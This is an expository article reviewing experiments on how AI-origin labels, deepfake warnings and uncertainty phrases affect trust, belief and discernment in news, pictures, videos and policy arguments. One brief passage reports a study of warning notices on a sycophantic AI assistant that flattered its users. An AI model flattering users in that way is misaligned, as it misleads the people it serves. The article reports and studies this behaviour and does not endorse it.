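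Only ten of the 47 studies looked at disclosure, and few of those tested anything like the labels that the law now requires. Three were an interview study, a survey and a study of newsroom practice, none of which included an experiment on labels. The only positive result came from an experiment on fact-checking help from a language model, not on a notice that AI wrote the news. Judging by the review's table, three experiments measured how people respond when a label names AI as the maker of a news text or picture, and none found an effect on credibility or trust. One put "human" or "AI" labels on sports articles, another attributed the same machine-written text to either an AI or a person, and the third labelled pictures in a news feed.

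The ten studies leave out two experiments that found a penalty, one by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi on headlines and one by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon on articles. With only ten studies, adding these two would noticeably change the overall result.

### Experiments that found a penalty

In *Or they could just not use it?* (2024), Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans each read one article written by a commercial AI system and attributed to an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the US president's son. Readers whose article was labelled as AI-generated rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no label.

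That difference is a little under 0.2 standard deviations, so most studies of the typical size in the review would have missed it. It may also understate a label's effect on unsuspecting readers. Of the participants who saw no label and left a comment, 19 per cent mentioned AI anyway, perhaps because of the outlet's name.

The drop was largest among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. People who didn't trust the news at all rated the outlet the same with or without the label, so an experiment with mostly such readers might find no average drop.

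Research on people who admit to using AI in their own work has found larger losses of trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

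Toff and Simon found a drop of about 7 per cent. Percentage drops from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how researchers number their scales. A fall from 5 to 4 is 20 per cent, but if the same scale started one point lower, the fall would be from 4 to 3, or 25 per cent. The situations also differ. A student expects the professor's own judgement and may feel cheated without it, whereas someone reading about a film premiere has less reason to care who wrote the article.

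Schilke and Reimann report in their abstract that the drop in trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. It also occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a broadcaster probably can't avoid it by pointing out that the law requires the label.

Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. This gives producers a reason to disclose it themselves, but only if they are likely to be caught. If exposure lowered trust twice as much as a label, for example, producers who stayed silent would lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. An anonymous TikTok account can also start again under another name, so losing trust does it little harm, whether the loss comes from a label or from exposure.

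### Judging the article or the outlet

Studies disagree partly because they ask people to judge different things. Toff and Simon's readers thought less of the outlet when they saw the label, but rated the article just as accurate (2.03 with the label and 2.06 without, on a four-point scale) and just as fair. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a similar split in an experiment by Rae. Readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its author had supposedly used AI, but thought an author who had used it was less qualified and had put in less effort.

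Licenji and Hoxha suggest that a label separately affects whether readers think the information is good and whether they think using AI is a proper way to make news. Readers can assess an article's plausibility directly, so a label may add little. They can't see how the newsroom works, so the label may be their main evidence about whether its methods are proper. Schilke and Reimann likewise attribute the penalty they found to a loss of perceived legitimacy.

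A reader can reasonably believe an article but trust its publisher less, because trust in an outlet is partly a prediction about its other articles. About 40 per cent of Toff and Simon's participants thought AI wrote news worse than people did, and only 11 per cent thought it did better. Someone who thinks AI writes news worse might find nothing wrong with a report about *Barbie* and still expect mistakes in the outlet's next one.

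Labels sometimes lower belief in the content as well. Altay and Gilardi found that people considered headlines less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a label based on Chinese, European and American rules and proposals also lowered perceived accuracy, but had only limited effects beyond that. These results may differ from Toff and Simon's because a headline gives readers little else to judge by, while a full article includes names, dates and details.

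The quality of the writing doesn't seem to cause the penalty. Gilardi and colleagues gave 599 people in Switzerland extracts from political articles that a journalist had written, that ChatGPT had rewritten, or that ChatGPT had generated from a headline and opening lines. Before participants learned how the articles had been produced, they rated the three kinds 3.39, 3.37 and 3.38 out of 5 for credibility.

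The researchers then told participants how their articles had been made and asked whether they would like to continue reading. Participants were more willing to continue if ChatGPT had rewritten their articles (3.08) or generated them (3.18) than if journalists had written them (2.48). They were no more willing to read AI-generated news in future, so Gilardi and colleagues think they may have been curious. Wanting to read on is different from trust, since a reader may want to look for mistakes. Measuring the effect of labels by clicks or reading time could therefore show a benefit where a questionnaire would show a loss.

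*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices on an AI assistant that flattered its users. A basic notice that the assistant was AI had no significant effect on how people saw it, and every estimated effect was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. Notices that warned about flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. This is probably because users already knew they were talking to software, so only the warning about flattery gave them new information.

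Schilke and Reimann, however, found a penalty even when people already suspected the use of AI. The two findings may be compatible, because people learn something about how a professor works when the professor admits to using AI, but learn nothing comparable about anyone's conduct from an assistant's notice. A label on a synthetic newsreader could work in both ways, since some viewers would learn from it that the newsreader is artificial and others that the broadcaster chose not to employ a person.

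Viewers usually know more about a broadcaster than Toff and Simon's readers knew about Intelligent Press. Years of watching a channel might soften the effect of a label, or make the use of AI feel like a greater betrayal. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that disclosures at ten real newsrooms both raised and lowered trust.

### When only some of the items come from AI

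The effect of an AI label can depend on what surrounds it. In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts and attributed some of them to AI. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, explain that attributing profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect.

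A plausible explanation is that guests compare hosts with each other. If only some hosts use AI, guests may wonder why those hosts didn't write their own profiles, but if every host uses it, guests can't learn anything about a particular host from that. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) applies the idea to Amazon, where buyers know that AI wrote some of the books but often can't check which.

This could explain some of the conflicting results, because experiments differ in whether people see one item or several, and in what researchers tell them about the rest. But a label can lower trust even when people don't see labelled and unlabelled items side by side. Toff and Simon's participants read only one article each, and the label still lowered their trust in the outlet. They may have compared the article with other news, which they presumably knew was mostly written by journalists.

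If the Replicant Effect extends to video, a label should lower trust in a presenter more on TikTok, among clips of real people, than on Mirage's channel, where every anchor was artificial. Ober reports that Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust may fade as AI becomes more common and people understand it better. Their experiments offer little support for this so far, since even people who used AI often had less trust in others who disclosed using it.

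### "Generated", "assisted" and longer notices

Altay and Gilardi concluded that the label on their headlines lowered belief because readers assumed AI had done all the work. If so, a label that describes a smaller role should lower belief less. Gilardi and colleagues cite some support for this from research on bylines, which found that the more AI appeared to contribute to an article, the less credible readers considered the article and its source. They also cite evidence that readers overestimate AI's role even when it is minor.

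Softer wording doesn't reliably prevent the penalty. In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" both for messages a person wrote with AI's help and for messages AI wrote entirely. Schilke and Reimann tested softer disclosures, such as that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its work, and trust still declined.

A longer notice might reassure readers by explaining what AI did and who checked it. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested this in a laboratory in the Netherlands. Each participant read four articles without a notice, then eight more with either one-line or detailed notices. The one-line notices described AI's role as either late editing or generating most of the article. The detailed ones listed what AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article, and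 gave an address for reporting errors.

The researchers recruited 40 people but excluded six from the analysis because they had missed or not read the notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. The remaining 34, with 16 in the one-line group and 18 in the detailed group, rated how fair, unbiased and accurate the articles were, for a total of up to 15 points.

| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
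|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles, of 15 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles, of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Paid to see an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

One-line notices did not lower trust scores. Detailed notices lowered them for lifestyle articles but not for political ones, although one might expect people to care more about AI's role in politics. Prajod and colleagues call the lifestyle drop statistically significant, but their figures are inconsistent, because the larger of two differences has the weaker significance level. The overall fall in subscriptions with detailed notices narrowly missed significance. The fall was significant only for articles written largely by AI, for which 4 of 18 people wanted to subscribe.

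"Paying" for a source meant spending a token from a supposedly limited supply. Prajod and colleagues intended this as a sign of distrust, but participants more often said they did it because the topic interested them. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so boredom or practice could have affected the later sessions. This matters less when comparing one-line with detailed notices, but that comparison involves only 34 people.

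Two-thirds of the participants nevertheless preferred the detailed notice, so readers can want more disclosure and still trust what they read less. Some valued the address for reporting errors as a sign of accountability. Licenji and Hoxha, drawing partly on interviews, suggest that notices describing AI's role and confirming human review may suit audiences better than the label "AI-generated" alone. The preferences of Prajod's participants fit this suggestion, but their trust scores don't support the idea that such notices protect an outlet's reputation.

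A detailed notice can also give the wrong impression of who did the work. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) showed 32 people four kinds of disclosure on news articles. Plain text was the least effective at conveying how people and AI had divided the work. A timeline organised by role made AI's contribution seem larger in mostly human-written articles, while one organised by task drew attention to the human contribution in mostly AI-written ones. An outlet could therefore choose a disclosure design that is truthful but makes its work look better.

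### A label beside a face

Nearly all these experiments used text or still pictures, and most of the studies that Licenji and Hoxha reviewed used written news, so they are indirect evidence about presenters, whose faces and voices may make a stronger impression than a byline. Huo and colleagues tested video presenters, but both carried a permanent AI notice, so the experiment could not measure the notice's effect. A direct test would show some viewers a presenter with a label and others the same presenter without one, then ask both groups how much they trusted the presenter, the report and the channel.

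An experiment with labelled photographs of faces comes closer to this situation. Mitrevska and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Anna Eiserbeck and colleagues told people that some photographs were authentic and others AI-generated, though all showed real people. When participants thought a smile was AI-generated, the usual early emotional response in their brain activity largely disappeared. Their response to angry faces was the same whatever they believed. If this holds for video, a label might make a presenter's smile less appealing but have little influence on how viewers respond to a stern expression.

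In October 2026, Mitrevska and colleagues reported an experiment in which 30 people looked at AI-generated faces and photographs of real people for four seconds each. Each face had no label or was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and the labels were sometimes false. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity and tracked their eyes.

Brain responses to real and AI-generated faces did not clearly differ, and labels seemed to matter more. Faces with a label tended to produce a larger response between 200 and 350 milliseconds, which the researchers link to noticing the label. Faces with a false label tended to produce a larger response between 300 and 500 milliseconds, which they link to reassessing the face. Both results are uncertain because the range of plausible values for each includes zero. Labels had no clear effect on a later response associated with emotion, although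 they did in Eiserbeck's experiment. Mitrevska and colleagues think the smiles in that experiment may explain the difference.

The eye-movement results are clearer. Labelling AI-generated faces increased the number of times people's eyes paused by about 4 per cent and shortened the pauses by about 5 per cent. Mitrevska and colleagues suggest that people may have been checking the face against the label. But the researchers counted pauses anywhere in the picture, including the corner with the label, so some of the extra pauses may have come from people reading the label.

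The experiment is also limited as evidence about convincing presenters, because Mitrevska and colleagues chose AI-generated faces that a separate group of 169 people had reliably recognised as artificial. A label may matter more on a face that would otherwise pass as real, because it tells viewers something they could not see for themselves. The experiment did not measure trust either, so a label that drew viewers' eyes may not have changed their opinion of the face.

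## Do labels help people believe what is true and discount what is false?

A label can lower trust without improving anyone's judgement, as Label A did in the earlier example of 100 claims. To test whether real labels improve judgement, researchers have to attach them to both true and false material and compare the effects. The few who have done this found that a notice about AI origin rarely helps people tell true from false, and in one experiment it made them much worse at it. Other researchers have found that many people who know a video is fake are still influenced by what it shows.

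### A label that made false posts more believable

In the spring of 2024, researchers showed 433 people in China eight short health posts, four accurate and four false, laid out like posts on Weibo, a social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight, basing the accurate ones on articles from an official rumour-debunking site and the false ones on the rumours those articles debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's reliability from 1 to 5.

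True and false posts were equally likely to carry the notice, so it gave no clue to accuracy, but participants did not ignore it. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model, in points above the average for an unlabelled false post.

| | No label | Label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 0.84 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| False posts | 0 | 0.71 | +0.71 |
| True minus false | 0.84 | −0.09 | −0.92 |

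People rated true posts clearly higher than false ones when the posts had no label, but rated the false ones slightly higher when they had one, although that reversal narrowly missed statistical significance. Average credibility was a quarter of a point higher with the label, but that average alone doesn't show that participants no longer rated true posts above false ones.

The effect varied by subject. For posts about food safety, the label raised the credibility of false posts by 1.05 points and lowered that of true ones by 0.31. For posts about preventing disease, the rise was roughly 0.4 and the fall roughly 0.1. More negative attitudes to AI gave people little protection, as the label still raised the credibility of false food safety posts by 0.69 points in this group and lowered that of true ones by 0.44.

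The label may only have made people unsure. People who are unsure about a post may choose the middle of the scale. The researchers had kept only true posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 in a trial run with 50 people. Uncertainty would therefore lower the scores of true posts and raise those of false ones, even if nobody had become more inclined to believe a falsehood.

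The numbers don't fit this explanation well. With labels, the ratings of true and false posts converged about 0.2 points below where the true posts had started. If the true posts still averaged at least 3.5 without a label, the false ones must have risen to about 3.4, past the middle of the scale. The model's estimates suggest they converged even higher, at around 3.7. Posts selected by their scores in a small trial can also drift towards the average when new people rate them, but that drift would affect labelled and unlabelled posts alike, because the labels were assigned at random.

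Even if uncertainty did explain everything, it would be a poor defence of the label, because a reader who finds a true post and a false post equally plausible can no longer tell which to believe.

The researchers suggest that the notice triggered the machine heuristic, so that a rumour seemed more objective once people thought a machine had written it. They add that the Chinese public is relatively optimistic about AI, which might explain why Western experiments haven't found the same effect. It may also matter that the false posts imitated pseudo-scientific rumours, though nobody has tested this. Readers might normally assume that the author of such a post is unreliable, and the notice might have led them to imagine a well-informed computer instead. Accurate posts would not have benefited in this way because they didn't give a bad impression of their author to begin with.

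Four false posts are also very few to generalise from, since one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result. Li and Yang, who also recruited participants in China, compared accurate and inaccurate texts with and without an AI label. They found that the label had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. The reversal needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as typical, but neither experiment suggests that a label helps.

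### Headlines lose credibility whether or not they are true

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people. In the first, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half listed as false by fact-checkers. Some headlines kept their original wording, and others were in versions written by ChatGPT. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy on a six-point scale, and the other half said how likely they would be to share each story.

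A label reading "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered headlines' accuracy ratings by 2.7 percentage points on average. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. The label therefore made people slightly more sceptical but left their ability to tell true from false about the same.

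Another group saw the false headlines labeled "false." The label lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.58 points and had no significant effect on the true ones, so the gap between ratings of true and false headlines grew to about 1.9 points. The comparison with the AI label is a little unfair, because the "false" label relied on someone having checked the stories. Still, it shows that participants were willing to change their minds when a label gave them relevant information.

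The AI label largely offset a small bias in favour of ChatGPT's wording. People rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written originals, although both reported the same stories. The label lowered ratings by 0.21 points, which made a labelled ChatGPT headline about as believable as an unlabelled human one. But ChatGPT's wording had raised ratings for true and false headlines alike, and removing that advantage from both did not help people tell them apart.

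In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant only that AI had polished a journalist's text, and the label then had no significant effect. An explanation like this keeps the label from raising doubts about accurate stories, but it would do the same for false ones.

### Pictures, and the claims that go with them

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports an experiment in which 1,354 people judged true and false claims in news posts, some with AI-generated pictures and others with pictures made by people. Labels on the AI-generated pictures reduced belief in the accompanying false claims, as lawmakers hope they will. But the labels also reduced belief in true claims with AI-generated pictures, and participants became more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures.

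The researchers conclude that people relied too much on the labels. A label about a picture's origin shows only whether a camera or a program produced it, but participants seem to have treated it as showing whether the post was true. A newspaper might illustrate an accurate report about a distant planet with an AI-generated picture, and a liar might attach a real photograph of a flood to a false story about another city.

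In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of labels. They distinguish labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn of harm by saying the content is false or could mislead. Across two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. One post claimed to show Donald Trump confronting police during an arrest in New York, and another claimed that Joe Biden had become a Buddhist. After some unrelated tasks, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

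Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27, although the difference between "AI-generated" and "false" could be due to chance. In the second, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people had the largest effect, a drop of 0.34 standard deviations. That effect was no larger than the separate effects of the label's two parts would predict.

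The plain "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. People share posts for amusement as well as information, so somebody might pass on a picture of Biden as a Buddhist because it is obviously invented. But their friends may not realize it is invented, particularly if the picture loses its label when it moves to another platform.

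All the pictures in these experiments were misleading, so any fall in belief counted as a success. A label that simply made people doubt everything would have looked just as effective. Participants may have read more into the label than its words justified, since those who saw "AI-generated" said it had at least somewhat helped them judge whether the content was true. If they made the same inference about an accurate picture, they would wrongly doubt it.

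A label that warns of harm avoids this problem if the people who apply it are usually right, because it then appears mainly on misleading material. Making people believe labeled material less would then improve their discernment almost automatically. But fact-checkers, rather than the audience, would have the difficult task of establishing that a claim is misleading, not merely that AI made the image.

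### What people conclude from a missing label

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled items. Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the false headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect, because readers seem to assume that an unlabelled headline has passed a check. Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

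When some false headlines carry warnings, readers are partly justified in inferring that headlines without warnings are true. Suppose a feed contains 50 true and 50 false headlines, and fact-checkers label 20 of the false ones. Of the remaining 80 headlines, 50 are true, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is true has risen from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Readers should therefore trust unlabelled headlines a little more than before, but they go wrong if they assume that the checkers caught every false one. Whether readers make that mistake or adjust correctly, they will trust the 30 unlabelled false headlines more.

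The same inference fails for AI labels. Suppose AI wrote 40 of the 100 headlines, 20 true and 20 false, and all 40 are labelled. Half of the 60 unlabelled headlines are true, as before, so a missing label is no reason to believe a headline. If honest publishers label their work and liars don't, as in the earlier example of 100 synthetic news videos, a missing label is even a reason for suspicion.

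Evidence is mixed on whether AI labels make unlabelled content more believable. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in the ratings of unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. In the second, the estimated change was 0.04 points on a six-point scale, and the results ruled out an increase of much more than 0.1. The picture experiment, however, found that labels made false claims more believable when they appeared with unlabelled, human-made pictures. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, cites further research in which labels increased belief in misleading AI-made posts that were left unlabelled.

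The difference may lie in what the label describes. A photograph can be evidence that something happened, but not if a program made it. When some pictures in a feed carry an AI label, viewers may assume the others are genuine photographs and give them more weight as evidence. A headline is only a claim, and knowing that a person wrote it doesn't show that it is true. If this explanation is right, a synthetic presenter without a label might seem more real on a platform where others have one, and an invented eyewitness would gain more credibility from seeming real than an invented newsreader would. Researchers have not tested either case.

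### Flagged deepfakes that still counted as evidence

The experiments described so far don't show how many people noticed or accepted the label. Clark and Lewandowsky put a written warning before some of their videos, then asked viewers whether the video was a deepfake and whether they believed the confession in it. In the first two experiments, an invented official named John Carter admits in a bar to taking a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer confesses to eating meat.

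In the first experiment, 75 people saw the deepfake after a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Another 100 got no warning and saw a real version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Both groups then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero labelled "impossible to say". The people who couldn't hear the confession gave an average of −0.40, close to the sensible answer of zero. Those who heard it in a video they had just been told was fake gave an average of 0.87. They also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

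In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky split 275 people into seven groups to measure how much of the video's influence the warning removed. Without a warning, the deepfake produced a guilt rating of 2.14, compared with −0.29 when noise hid the confession. The specific warning lowered the rating to 0.62, so it removed a little over 60 per cent of the deepfake's influence. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the rating almost as far, to 0.73, without making people any more likely to think that this video was fake.

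The third experiment, with 223 people, had no version with a hidden confession. Viewers of the real video without a warning gave 2.00, and viewers of the deepfake with a warning gave 1.04.

Participants also explained their answers in their own words. The table shows the share in each group who thought the person was guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| What people saw | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
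|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, general reminder | – | 63% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Real video, no warning | – | 90% | 83% |
| Real video, specific warning | – | 66% | 79% |
| Confession drowned out | 12% | 10% | – |

Some viewers of the real videos also received the warning, although it was untrue. In the second experiment, it lowered their rating of the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.29, so a false warning on a genuine recording could help a corrupt official. In the third experiment, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

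### People who accepted the warning

A simple explanation for these results is that people didn't believe the warning. Many cited visual flaws rather than the warning as their reason for thinking the video was fake, so they may have preferred to judge for themselves. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at participants who were warned before the deepfake and afterwards said it was fake.

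In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers accepted the warning. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, and 54 per cent of them still relied on the confession. In the second, 47 people accepted either the specific warning or the general one. Their average rating was lower, at 0.43, but still higher than that of people who couldn't hear the confession, and 45 per cent of them relied on it. In the third, 30 people accepted the warning. Their average rating was 0.67, and half of them relied on the confession.

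This isn't quite proof that people believe what they know to be fake, because the group seems to include participants who answered that the video was "maybe" a deepfake, and partial doubt justifies partial belief. Suppose a viewer would otherwise think Carter as likely to be guilty as innocent, and a genuine confession would raise the chance of guilt to 95 per cent. If the viewer is 80 per cent sure that the video is fake, the chance of guilt is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50, or 59 per cent. That viewer could fairly answer "maybe yes", and the average ratings of warned viewers were near or below that point on the scale. A viewer who is certain that the video is fake should give the confession no weight, but the averages don't show how such viewers answered.

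Clark and Lewandowsky raise a different doubt, because Carter and Palmer were characters in a story and the deepfake was fake even within that story. Participants may have answered the way people do when they call the murderer in a crime film guilty, knowing that an actor plays the part. Some may have lost track of what was supposed to be real inside the story. The researchers found no sign of this in the written explanations, but they say they can't rule it out.

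The setting also gave participants little other information. A real official would deny taking the bribe, colleagues would comment, and reporters might find out who made the video. Any of these could further weaken the deepfake's influence or keep it in the news longer.

### A warning and a dishonest witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether a second reason for doubt would make deepfake warnings more effective. Each had 1,250 British adults, far more than before. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident in a text that quoted a local politician, Christian Whittaker, only on the danger of the road and the need to punish the driver. Most participants then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast said that she had seen Whittaker at the wheel.

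Some viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. The warning clearly reduced their belief in Whittaker's guilt, but in both experiments they still thought him guiltier than people who had read only the written account did.

In the first experiment, Spearing and colleagues also varied the witness's accent. British viewers believed her more with an Indian accent than with a British one, and were less likely to think the video was fake. The researchers had expected her to be less credible with an Indian accent, because earlier research had found such a prejudice. They suspect that people notice flaws in artificial speech more easily when the accent is their own. This fits their finding that, among viewers who saw the British-accented video without a warning, those who were more suspicious of it tended to give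 lower guilt ratings.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. The socialite introduction and the deepfake warning each reduced belief in the accusation, but the warning made less difference when the witness was introduced as the socialite. Together they removed only about half of the effect the video had when the witness was introduced as the doctor and there was no warning.

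The published statistics imply that the woman's reputation still affected people who had read the deepfake warning, about half as much as it affected those who hadn't. They also imply that a record of fraud lowered belief at least as much as the warning did. If the video is fake, she never made the accusation, so her record shouldn't matter. But some of its effect may again be reasonable, because the warning described the video only as likely fake, and viewers who thought it might be real had reason to consider who was speaking.

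Warned viewers also found the voiceover less reliable, particularly when it praised the witness. It is hard to say whether this was an unfair side effect, since the voiceover opened the same flagged video. Each participant saw only one video, so the experiment can't show whether warned viewers would also have doubted the next one.

Spearing and colleagues connect their results to the continued influence effect, in which misinformation often keeps shaping people's judgements after a clear correction. One explanation is that people try to build a complete account of an event. Removing a false detail leaves an uncomfortable gap, so they keep using the detail until they have something to replace it. The accident story had such a gap, because nobody knew who had been driving and only the fake witness gave a name. If this explanation is right, a warning should work better when it comes with an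 alternative, such as evidence that somebody else was driving. The experiments didn't test this.

Ordinary labels may well have less effect than this warning, which stayed on screen for at least five seconds before the video and explicitly told viewers to expect false content.

### Policy arguments with and without an AI label

Labels seem to affect persuasion through argument even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as importing medicines or letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

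Gallegos and colleagues chose policy issues on which few people have firm opinions, so that the messages could change people's views. They had GPT-4o write persuasive messages using evidence and expert endorsement, then corrected any factual errors by hand. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Some of that rise could reflect participants guessing what the researchers wanted, because no group answered twice without reading a message, but this problem doesn't affect the comparison between labels. People who knew AI had written the message moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. The label could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of the messages' effect. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message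 was or whether they would share it.

Participants had noticed the labels, since 92 per cent of those who saw one believed it. Excluding those who did not believe their label hardly changed the comparison between the AI label and no label. The AI label did 1.8 points worse than the human label, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Older participants were the exception, and moved about 3 points less for an AI expert than for a human one.

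The label's wording probably favoured the AI, since "expert AI model" is flattering and a bare "AI-generated" might have put more readers off. Among those who saw no label, 31 per cent already thought that AI had written the message, so they would have learned nothing new from a label. The study dates from summer 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which 554 people discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, and did so more when people thought they were talking to a human. In both cases the messages argued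 against misinformation, so a label that made them less persuasive would have left people believing more falsehoods.

A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with about 54,000 participants to compare AI and human communicators. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, the two were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. In one-way communication such as newscasts, AI had a greater effect on behaviour than humans did. The analysis did not look specifically at labels, but it makes a large general penalty for AI authorship unlikely.

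### Why an argument can survive a label and a confession can't

Gallegos and colleagues present the failure of labels to reduce persuasion as a shortcoming of labelling policy. It is one if the policy is meant to reduce AI's influence, but readers were not necessarily mistaken to be persuaded.

Readers can judge for themselves the argument that because colleges earn money from their athletes, they should share it with them. The strength of that argument does not depend on who wrote it, so readers who found it convincing had no reason to change their minds again when they learned that the author was a machine.

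Most arguments also contain facts that readers can't check immediately, such as how much the colleges earn. Authorship matters for these facts because readers have to trust the author, and language models sometimes invent figures. Gallegos and colleagues had removed the factual errors, so participants were right to accept the facts, but they didn't know that anyone had checked them. A label might help by prompting people to look up a doubtful number. To test this, researchers would have to put the same label on sound messages and on messages with false figures, and see whether belief falls only for the second kind. This experiment had no messages with false figures.

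A video of Carter confessing to taking a bribe is evidence if a real event caused the recording. His guilt would explain why he said the words, and his saying them would explain why the camera captured them. In a deepfake, the words are there only because somebody chose to write them, and that person could have written the same words about an innocent man. Clark and Lewandowsky make this point when they argue that people should disregard a video they know is fake, at least on matters of fact. Carter may still have taken the bribe, but a video known to be fake is no reason to think so.

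A synthetic newsreader falls between these cases. Viewers don't normally take a newsreader's face as evidence for the news, whose reliability depends on the people who gathered and checked it. When Aisha Gaban revealed at the end of *Dispatches* that she didn't exist, viewers lost a reason to believe she had been to the places where she seemed to be standing, but they had little new reason to doubt what the programme's journalists had found about jobs. By contrast, someone who learns that a video of a minister's confession is fake should give up everything they concluded from it.

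Under the European rules, the same two-letter icon could appear on both Gaban's report and the minister's confession. A viewer who discounts everything with the icon by the same moderate amount will doubt the report too much and the confession too little.

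## What might work better than a label?

A better remedy than the AI icon would lower belief in wrong claims without lowering belief in right ones. Researchers have tried several remedies with AI assistants, whose users can be asked questions with known answers. Most make people more cautious, but few help them judge when to be cautious.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

An assistant could tell users when it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies from a fictional search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the replies opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could also search the web.

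People accepted 48 per cent of wrong replies that began with "I'm not sure" and 56 per cent of those that didn't. For right replies, the figures were 89 and 92 per cent. An impersonal version of the opening was less selective, lowering acceptance of wrong replies from 67 to 52 per cent but also of right ones from 95 to 83.

Both phrases helped overall because half the replies were wrong. If the same percentages held for a more accurate assistant, "I'm not sure" would do more harm than good once the assistant was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. The threshold for the impersonal phrase would be about 57 per cent.

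However, Kim and colleagues chose at random which replies would express doubt, so users could not tell from the phrases which replies were wrong. An assistant that expressed doubt only about its wrong answers would not discourage users from accepting its correct ones. On these figures, users would still accept nearly half of the wrong answers, though they might pay more attention to the warnings once they learned that they reliably signalled errors.

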